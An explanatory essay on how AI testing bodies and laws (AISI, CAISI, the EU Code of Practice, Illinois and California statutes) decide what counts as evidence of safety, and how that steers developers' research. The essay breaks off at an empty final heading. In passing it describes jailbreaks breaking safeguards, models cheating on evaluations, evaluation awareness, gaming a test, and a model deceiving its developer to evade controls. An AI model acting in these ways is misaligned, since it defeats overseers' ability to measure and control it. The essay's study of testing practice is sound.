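# How the evidence standards of AI testing bodies shape developers' safety work

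## What is an evidence standard in AI testing?

AI testing bodies are government institutes and independent organisations that examine advanced AI models for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of this work happens in the days or weeks before a release. Their findings can affect what a developer releases and with what protections, so it matters what they accept as evidence that a model is safe enough. A developer with a launch date and a limited number of safety researchers has more reason to produce evidence that testers will credit than to do work that no tester looks at. It is uncertain how strongly this incentive affects developers, and there is little direct evidence.

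The British government launched its testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is part of the US standards agency NIST and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. METR, one of the independent evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) and tries to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

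These bodies need a developer's invitation to test a model before its release. AISI, for example, has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers let testers in partly because they get free help. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says outside testers can independently confirm a company's claims, find weaknesses its staff missed and, if they work for a state body, contribute knowledge of national security threats. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stresses that outside testing can also win the trust of governments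 and customers. Testers' accounts of their own usefulness call for some skepticism, since testers need to be invited back.

### The five choices

An evidence standard is the written or customary rule for what a developer must show before a testing body accepts a safety claim. Evidence is admissible if the body will give it weight under that rule. The rule involves five choices: which claim the developer has to establish, which kinds of evidence count, who produces the evidence, how strong it must be, and whom an unclear result counts against. Much of this is customary rather than written. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI described a field with almost no established standards of best practice, and evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that they still had no common rules for working with the companies they assess.

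The claim that a model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a pathogen can mean different things, depending on how a testing body reads it. "Help" needs a comparison. Almost any chatbot is more helpful than no information at all, but it is harder to be more helpful than a search engine. In its early work, AISI found that search engines and language models often gave users much the same information, though in some uses a model could coach and troubleshoot in a way that might go beyond search. "Making" could mean one laboratory step or the whole process from obtaining material to producing a working agent. "A model" could mean the bare system or the product with its protections switched on.

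Two kinds of test address that last ambiguity. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, and testers usually want the model's protections off when they run one. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model withstand misuse. The pathogen claim can be true because the model lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but a novice cannot extract it. A developer who wants to establish the claim can therefore work on what the model knows or on its safeguards.

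A test of what a model can do alone may not show how much it would help a person. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test in which two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI did not measure how much the same models would help a human attacker, so the result is direct evidence about autonomous hacking but only a hint about how much the models would help novices.

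*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI policy with medicine, where evidence-based policy has often prioritised randomised trials. It argues that AI policy has to admit a broader range of evidence, including simulations and historical cases, because the science of AI evaluation is immature. That seems right given how little is known, but a wider range of admissible evidence also gives a developer more freedom to choose whichever kind makes its model look good.

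Who produces the evidence matters for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks government institutes, which can test any public model without asking its developer. AISI, for example, has tested sets of publicly available systems. Before a release, however, the institutes have access only to what the developer agrees to share.

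Strength covers sample size, testers' skill and effort in drawing out a model's abilities, and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four, NPR reports. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A finding of "no meaningful help" after four days is weaker evidence than the same finding after twenty.

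### Five ways to test the pathogen claim

A score on a set of questions is the easiest evidence to produce. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. In the procedure that AISI later described, a language model grades the answers against marking guides written by experts, the testers check its grades against human ones, and the whole run takes a few days. The weakness of this evidence is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model that can answer a microbiology question may still be unable to get a person with no laboratory experience through a failed procedure. AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. If a testing body accepted a low score as proof of safety, the obvious work for a developer would be to filter hazardous biology out of the training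 data or train the model to decline such questions. Both are real safety measures. A developer can also check the score after every training run, which makes the work easy to manage but also makes it easy to over-optimise for the score.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, biologists talk with the model. They can follow up a vague answer, pretend that a step has gone wrong, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model takes them. This reveals troubleshooting ability that a question set would miss. But experts are poor substitutes for novices, and the error can go in either direction, because experts know what to ask and also spot wrong answers that would have misled a beginner for a month. According to AISI, testers usually try each scenario only once, so the findings give little indication of how often the model would behave that way. A developer facing this standard would hire its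 own biologists, rehearse the same scenarios, and fix the model's responses in the conversations that went badly.

A trial with novices tests the claim most directly. Researchers randomly assign inexperienced people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, give both groups a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, and count how many in each group succeed. AISI calls such trials human uplift studies. The harmless task may not represent the harmful one well, and AISI says that testers must validate such proxies carefully with experts in the field. The trials are also slow. AISI allowed several weeks for its most intensive tier of testing, which can include these studies, while Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A standard built on novice trials would push developers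 to set up experiments long before launch, pay for laboratory space, and study how ordinary people use a model. Little of that work would make the model safer by itself, but developers would know much better whether it had a problem.

Testers who attack a model's safeguards assume that the model may be able to give forbidden help, and they try to get it through cleverly worded requests (jailbreaks) or further training. When AISI tried this with the company Faculty AI on early models, basic prompting broke the protections immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. The developer's natural response is to add protections around the model, with classifiers that screen requests and replies, account monitoring, and quick fixes for each new jailbreak. These measures don't remove the model's knowledge, so most of them no longer protect anybody if someone steals the model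 or the developer publishes it for download.

Analysis of the model's internals depends on how much access the developer gives testers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a tester can question the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, a tester can inspect the whole system, including the internal activity behind each answer, and can retrain the model. To check the pathogen claim, a tester with white-box access could retrain a model that seems to lack knowledge of virology. If the knowledge came back quickly, that would suggest it was there all along. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that a test misses.

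Researchers disagree about how much weight such evidence deserves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and accepts that it has blind spots, but holds that observed outputs can be attributed to the system with certainty, while other evidence is less conclusive. Cen and Alur's argument has merit for a novice who will only ever see outputs, but internals matter more when the worry is that a reassuring output is misleading. The choice also affects research, because better methods of reading a model's internals do little to help a developer's case before a testing body that admits only outputs.

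### When the result is unclear

Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. The statistician starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data fit it badly enough. They liken this default to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The threshold for overturning it determines how often the auditor will raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

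Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the default. Suppose 50 novices work with the internet alone and 5 of them complete the task, while 50 others also have the model and 8 complete it. The success rates are 10% and 16%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +19 points. The model might be a slight hindrance, or it might nearly triple a novice's chances.

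The same trial data lead to different decisions depending on the rule. Under the rule "prove it is dangerous", the default assumption is that the model gives no help, and the whole interval would have to lie above zero to overturn it. Part of the interval does not, so the developer may release the model. Under the rule "prove it is not", the testing body first has to decide how much help is meaningful, say 10 points. The default assumption is then that the model adds at least that much, and the whole interval would have to lie below 10 to overturn it. Part of the interval does not, so the developer has to hold the model back or add protections.

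The two rules also give developers different reasons to fund research. If the tester must prove danger, an inconclusive trial suits the developer, who has no reason to fund a larger one, so improving the test is left to the testing body. If the developer must prove safety, uncertainty costs it money, so it would want bigger trials. The required size grows quickly as the effect to be ruled out gets smaller. If 10% of novices succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point effect, and about 560 in each group for a 5-point effect. Many developers would build stronger safeguards instead of paying for such trials, which changes the claim they are defending.

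Shifting the burden of proof to the developer penalises noisy measurement but does not guarantee honest measurement, because a biased trial can still produce a precise, reassuring result. For example, bored participants with no reason to succeed will show little benefit from any model. AISI therefore treats participants' incentives and attention checks as part of test design.

AISI does not set a formal burden of proof. It says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. An unclear AISI result therefore leaves the developer free to go ahead unless another rule, such as the developer's own policy, prevents it. CAISI's remit may also favour the developer when the evidence is unclear. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to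 biosecurity. Read literally, the phrase means that whoever suspects a danger must demonstrate it, though it could mean only that CAISI should avoid speculative subjects.

### Three responses to a standard

Suppose a testing body announces that it will accept the pathogen claim if a model scores low enough on a set of virology questions. A developer could lower the score by making the model less dangerous. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, the model would know less, and a novice who tried to use it for harm would get less help.

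The developer may have staffed this work by moving people from another project, such as research into whether its models try to evade human oversight. This is reallocation, a shift of real safety effort from work that doesn't yield admissible evidence to work that does. Often the testing body wanted this shift, and it is a gain if the developer had been neglecting biology. But if the abandoned project would have prevented more damage than the data filtering does, total risk rises while every published result improves, even though nobody has cheated and the virology score is accurate.

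Building to the test means improving the result without a matching improvement in the safety that the test is meant to measure. Here the developer might train the model to decline anything phrased like an exam question. The score would fall, but the danger would remain, because a patient user who describes a failed experiment in ordinary conversation would still get good advice. Engineers can do this without intending to deceive anyone if they tune a model against the one number they have.

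According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for how they score on it. AISI's 101 microbiology questions gave a fair picture of progress between 2021 and 2023 partly because the developers of the tested models had no reason to lower their scores. If a model's release depended on a low score, the same result would deserve much more suspicion. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential because developers who knew them could manipulate the results.

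Only building to the test is gaming, because only then does the result stop measuring the property accurately. A new test of the same property, with different questions or a different format, should therefore expose building to the test, but it will not expose reallocation. If a developer stopped all its oversight research to work on biology, its model would pass every new virology test. An outsider would need to know where the developer's researchers and computing time had gone to see what work the developer had given up for that improvement.

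## What do testing bodies and laws now accept as evidence?

As of October 2026, a developer does not need a testing body's approval to release a model in Britain, the United States or the European Union. The evidence it must provide depends on the agreements it has signed and on laws that mostly hold it to its own written safety policy. Evaluators have also developed some shared methods. These standards mainly specify how to look for danger. Very few set a maximum acceptable level of risk, and the developer usually decides what to do about the findings.

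### Testing by agreement

AISI draws on question sets, probing by experts, trials with novices and attacks on safeguards, but it sets no pass mark. After a bad result, the developer can fix the problem, add protections or release the model anyway. AISI can put pressure on developers by publishing what it finds, but this pressure is weaker because AISI depends on them to invite it to test.

CAISI has written agreements with five developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The May agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after public release, sometimes in classified settings and with specialists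 from other agencies. CAISI's remit focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

CAISI's tests of models with reduced or missing safeguards show what an attacker could do with a stolen model, or with one whose protections had failed. In these tests, a developer would get credit for removing dangerous knowledge from its model, but not for building filters around it. CAISI cannot block a release, and outsiders have trouble finding out whether a bad result changed anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

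Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a federal test that covers only cyber capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

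Under the order, a developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance.

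A high score on the federal benchmark means that the government considers a model unusually capable at cyber operations and wants to see it early. The order does not specify how good the model's safeguards must then be, or what the developer should do if 30 days of testing are inconclusive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Because the benchmark is classified, it will be harder for developers to train for, but also harder for outsiders to check.

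Although the order's wording is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows of this case might reasonably expect a worrying cyber result to have more serious consequences than the order provides for.

### European law

The European Union has the most demanding legally binding standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers one way to show compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can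 fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer must establish that the risks from its model are acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must include a safety margin for uncertainty and may not go ahead if the risks fail those criteria. Under these rules, an unclear result counts against the developer. However, the developer is the first to judge whether its model meets the criteria, and it explains its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a report at about the time of release.

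The Code accepts many kinds of evidence, from question sets to trials with human participants, and covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but it is stricter about the quality of that evidence. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by an international network of government institutes, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model and not a mistake in the test. External validity means that the result also holds in real use. Reproducibility means that another team repeating the test would get much the same result. Even if a single session of expert probing uncovered something alarming, it would be hard to show that the finding was reproducible.

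A signatory must normally also have independent outside evaluators test its model, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that the duty applies only in specified scenarios. One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks for the relevant risk. The other exemption covers a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none. That developer must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

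Both exemptions are defensible, because outside evaluators are scarce and repeating every test for a minor update would waste their time. But under the first, a low benchmark score can exempt a developer from the more thorough examination that might have shown the score to be misleading. The Code also calls for giving outsiders "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice.

### American state law

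Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The law follows the template of earlier laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under that template, a large developer publishes a safety framework and is then bound by it. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

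Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds. If a developer promises in its framework to run a novice trial before each release, the auditor can check that the trial took place and that the developer reviewed the result as promised.

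A company that breaches its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which gives developers some reason to keep their commitments few and vague. The effect may be small, since even for a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Publication may also encourage fuller and more precise commitments, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks.

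The auditor gets much better access than most outside testers do now. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor cannot stop a release, but the state's attorney general can sue if the report reveals a breach.

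The law's definition of catastrophic risk also sets the baseline for judging whether a model gives dangerous help. The definition covers, for example, expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore argue that its chatbot adds nothing to what a textbook provides, but it can't use a competitor's chatbot for that comparison. Without that restriction, once one model gave out dangerous information, developers of later models could have cited it to exclude the same risk.

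Illinois also collects evidence that pre-release tests cannot supply. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the behaviour appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, because a duty to report every such finding would discourage developers from looking for this behaviour. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

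California has chosen to regulate AI auditors first. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant has to show its competence, explain how it handles conflicts of interest, and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state will therefore judge whether organisations are fit to assess AI risks by methods they propose themselves.

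California's enacted SB 813 gives AI developers a modest incentive to commission independent risk assessments but does not require them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard that the law identifies is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, fairly presents the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for such assessments. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final text has neither.

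AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits covered by the law, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. Those who break the rules can lose their registration. MLex (2026), a legal news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements. For now, neither law requires developers to prove much that is new.

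On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms concern how a company supervises itself, and no court can enforce them.

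### Shared methods for testers

The laws leave much of the detail of testing to evaluators. The most official attempt to supply that detail comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including AISI and CAISI. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, which is not binding. The guide builds on draft American guidance, and NIST (2026) said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guide's intended readers include organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

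The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software or another language model scores the answers. An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it should measure, then looks for a suitable benchmark. NAAIMES recommends inspecting individual questions and considering whether the model could have seen them in training. The evaluator should also run each question several times and record whether the model's safeguards were on.

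One of its more useful rules concerns elicitation, which means adjusting instructions and settings to draw out a model's full ability. An evaluator who makes these adjustments on the same questions that produce the final score will overestimate what the model can do. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with two to five questions for exploration, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning the settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final measurement.

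This protection makes the result less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 virology questions, the evaluator reserves 50 for the final measurement, and the model gets half of those right. If each question counts as an independent trial, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071,

so the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. With all 200 questions it would be about ±7 points. An evaluator with a small benchmark has to choose between a precise score that tuning may have inflated and a cleaner score with a wide margin. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more.

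The guide tells evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model searching online for the answers. It also tells them to report evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whenever the model expresses it. Such a model may behave differently in ordinary use, so a good score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves there. NAAIMES adds that a model may be aware of the test without saying so.

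The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all this advice and still not know whether a model is safe enough to release. It also excludes safeguard tests, expert assessments, human uplift studies, most of the special problems of testing agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NAAIMES acknowledges the bias this can introduce, warning that a decision to automate "can create selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so that evaluators measure a convenient proxy instead of the thing they care about.

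The network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first, and it may cover the other methods later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that its next guidance will focus particularly on agents. It also describes individual members' work on some of the gaps. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model, in realistic conditions. The French institute recommends that an evaluator with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. That condition would be hard to meet for many current tests of frontier models, because nobody has committed in advance to act on the result.

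The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, drew up AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. It is probably the source of the evaluators' 20-day rule. Results produced under these conditions are easier to trust, but an evaluation can still measure the wrong thing. AEF-1 also cannot stop a developer from offering less time if another evaluator will accept it.

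### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels do not rate how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could receive a high level if its audit was very thorough.

AAL-1 is the highest level that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mostly about a particular system. To check the pathogen claim, the auditor might test the version the company supplied and take the company's word that the public will get the same one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

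At AAL-2, auditors get more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. The auditor of the pathogen claim might now read the company's internal test results and ask the staff who ran the tests whether anyone had left out an unfavorable finding. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

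Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access, in proportion to the audit's purpose, to governance records, staff interviews and information about how a company allocates its computing power. An audit with this kind of access could also detect reallocation. The auditor would still need a view on how much effort each kind of safety research deserves, which the levels do not provide.

At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and pilot audits to make them so.

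The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4. To exclude deception about the pathogen claim, an auditor would need to know that the company had no undisclosed version of the model, that the test records were complete, and that the tested version was the one in use. The company controls the computers that hold all this evidence. An auditor would need to verify what ran on them without making it easier for anyone to steal the model or the company's secrets. Financial auditors face a similar conflict and handle it by following confidentiality rules and working on company premises. Brundage and colleagues would borrow those methods and add new ones, such as AI tools that summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Such audits would also require many more qualified auditors than exist today.

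No law described here requires a particular AAL. The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in the documents the auditor can see, but the auditor uses them for the narrower purpose of checking whether the company complied with the law.

### Where the standards agree and differ

The table applies the five choices to the government programmes, laws and agreements.

| Standard | Claim at issue | Evidence, producer and strength | Unclear result | Force and effect of a bad result |
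|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Many methods, by AISI; no fixed strength | Developer may proceed | Voluntary; developer decides how to respond |
| CAISI agreements | Whether a model poses national security risks | Government tests, often with safeguards reduced; no public pass mark | Developer may proceed | Voluntary; no power to block release |
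| Executive Order 14409 | Whether a model's cyber ability reaches a threshold | Classified government benchmark | Left to the NSA director's judgement | Voluntary; the model qualifies for early government access |
| EU Code of Practice | That systemic risks are acceptable | Developer's tests, usually with outside evaluators; must be valid and reproducible | Counts against the developer | Optional route to meeting binding duties; no release if risks are unacceptable, and possible fines |
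| Illinois SB 315 | That the developer complies with the law and its own framework | Yearly independent audit from 2028; "substantial" compliance | Depends on the developer's framework | Binding; published report and possible civil penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | That an auditor is competent and independent | Application to a state agency, and registration | Agency decides | Binding on auditors; possible loss of designation or registration |
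| White House accord | That a company supervises itself properly | Internal controls and an external auditor | Not specified | Voluntary; no legal penalty |

Together, these standards give the most weight to misuse abilities that a tester can measure. Cyber ability, for example, has a classified federal benchmark, falls within CAISI's remit and is among the EU's four risks. This is partly because governments already have national security staff who understand hacking and biological weapons, and probably also because these abilities are easier to measure. Testers can see whether a model takes over a simulated network, but they have no equally clear way to tell whether it would deceive its developer.

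The laws do cover that second danger. The EU Code lists loss of control, and Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. But the international guide leaves out propensity evaluations, the kind most relevant to whether a model would try to evade control. A developer can show that its model has low cyber ability by following an agreed procedure and comparing the result with other models, but to show that the model won't resist oversight, it has to design much of the evidence itself without knowing whether a regulator will find it persuasive.

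Most of the testing also examines one model shortly before release. A single model is convenient to test, and the developer can still easily change its plans at that point. This approach is poorly suited to dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally, or when several systems work together. Illinois goes furthest beyond this pattern, with its reports on internal use and its audit of company practice. CAISI can test again after release, and the EU Code requires developers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life.

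The standards differ most in how they treat uncertainty. Suppose a trial of the pathogen claim is inconclusive. If AISI or CAISI had run it, the developer could still release the model. A signatory to the EU Code would have to account for the uncertainty in its safety margin and withhold the model if that made the risk unacceptable. In Illinois, whether the developer could release the model would depend on what it had promised to do in such a case. The federal cyber benchmark would not reflect the inconclusive result.

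## Why would an evidence standard redirect a developer's research?

Reallocation, the shift of safety effort towards work that testers will credit, is an instance of a problem that economists have long studied. The standard treatment goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. The teachers have a reason to work harder, but also to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the right reward for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. If the employer can't measure an important task at all, the best contract may be a flat wage.

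### Measured and unmeasured work

A small version of their model needs only two quantities. Let m be the amount of safety work that yields admissible evidence (measured work) and u the amount that doesn't (unmeasured work). The developer chooses both to maximise

(a + w)m + bu − (m² + u² + 2gmu)/2.

Here a and b are what a unit of each kind of work is worth to the developer before any tester is involved, perhaps because customers want it or the staff believe in it. The reward for producing admissible evidence is w. The last term is the cost of the work, which rises faster the more the developer does. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how far the two kinds of work compete for the same people and computers. When g is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive.

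At the developer's best choice, one more unit of either kind of work brings in exactly what it costs:

a + w = m + gu
b = u + gm

Solving these two equations gives

m = (a + w − gb) / (1 − g²)
u = (b − g(a + w)) / (1 − g²)

When a = b = 1 and g = 0.5, a developer with no reward does 0.67 units of each kind of work. A reward of 0.5 raises measured work to 1.33 units and halves unmeasured work to 0.33, so the developer does more safety work in total. The developer has reallocated its effort without building to the test, since every unit of measured work is real safety work.

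Whether models become safer depends on what the lost work was worth. Suppose a unit of measured work adds one unit of safety and a unit of unmeasured work adds k units, so that total safety is m + ku. As w rises, total safety changes at the rate

(1 − kg) / (1 − g²),

which is positive only when k is below 1/g, here 2. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable (k = 1), the reward of 0.5 raises total safety from 1.33 to 1.67. If unmeasured work is three times as valuable, total safety falls from 2.67 to 2.33. Nobody knows k for real safety research, and people who disagree about which AI dangers are most serious would give very different estimates.

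Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward has the same numerator. In the notation used here, it is

w = (1 − kg) / (1 + rσ²(1 − g²)),

where σ² is the noise in the test and r is the developer's dislike of risk. This counts the developer's costs as well as the safety gained. With k = 1 and a perfectly precise test, the best reward is 0.5, and a noisier test calls for a smaller one. If k is above 2, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean penalising good results. A developer that can do badly on purpose would exploit that, so the tester should settle for no reward at all.

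The threshold of 1/g applies only if the developer can expand its safety effort, which it probably can't do a few weeks before a launch. If the number of research hours is fixed, every hour of measured work replaces an hour of unmeasured work, and the reward improves safety only if k is below 1. A demand for new evidence is therefore more likely to do harm at short notice than if it is made two years ahead.

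Adding m and ku also assumes that enough of one kind of work can make up for having none of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a case where it can't. A homeowner wants a building job finished on time and done with care. Only timeliness is easy to check, but a job done without care is worthless. If the contractor divides a single pool of attention between the two, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the homeowner can measure lateness perfectly. Safety research might resemble this case if, for example, a model that resists oversight could cause a catastrophe however limited its virology capabilities were.

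When g is negative, rewarding measured work increases unmeasured work instead of crowding it out. Suppose a developer builds tools to draw out a model's hidden abilities for a cyber test, and its oversight researchers then use the same tools to look for deception. With g = −0.5, the reward of 0.5 raises measured work from 2.00 to 2.67 and unmeasured work from 2.00 to 2.33. A testing body that withheld the reward for fear of crowding out unmeasured work would get less of both. The sign of g probably varies by subject. Filtering biology out of training data competes with deception research for staff and computing time and shares little else with it, so g is likely to be positive there.

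A developer can also reduce the competition between measured and unmeasured work by reorganising. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, because it can then reward the first strongly without drawing the second away from the hard-to-measure work. An AI company could do this by giving its unmeasured research a separate team and a protected budget. That protection would depend on the managers' commitment to it, since they also want the test result and set the size of each team.

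### When an unsafe model is worth submitting

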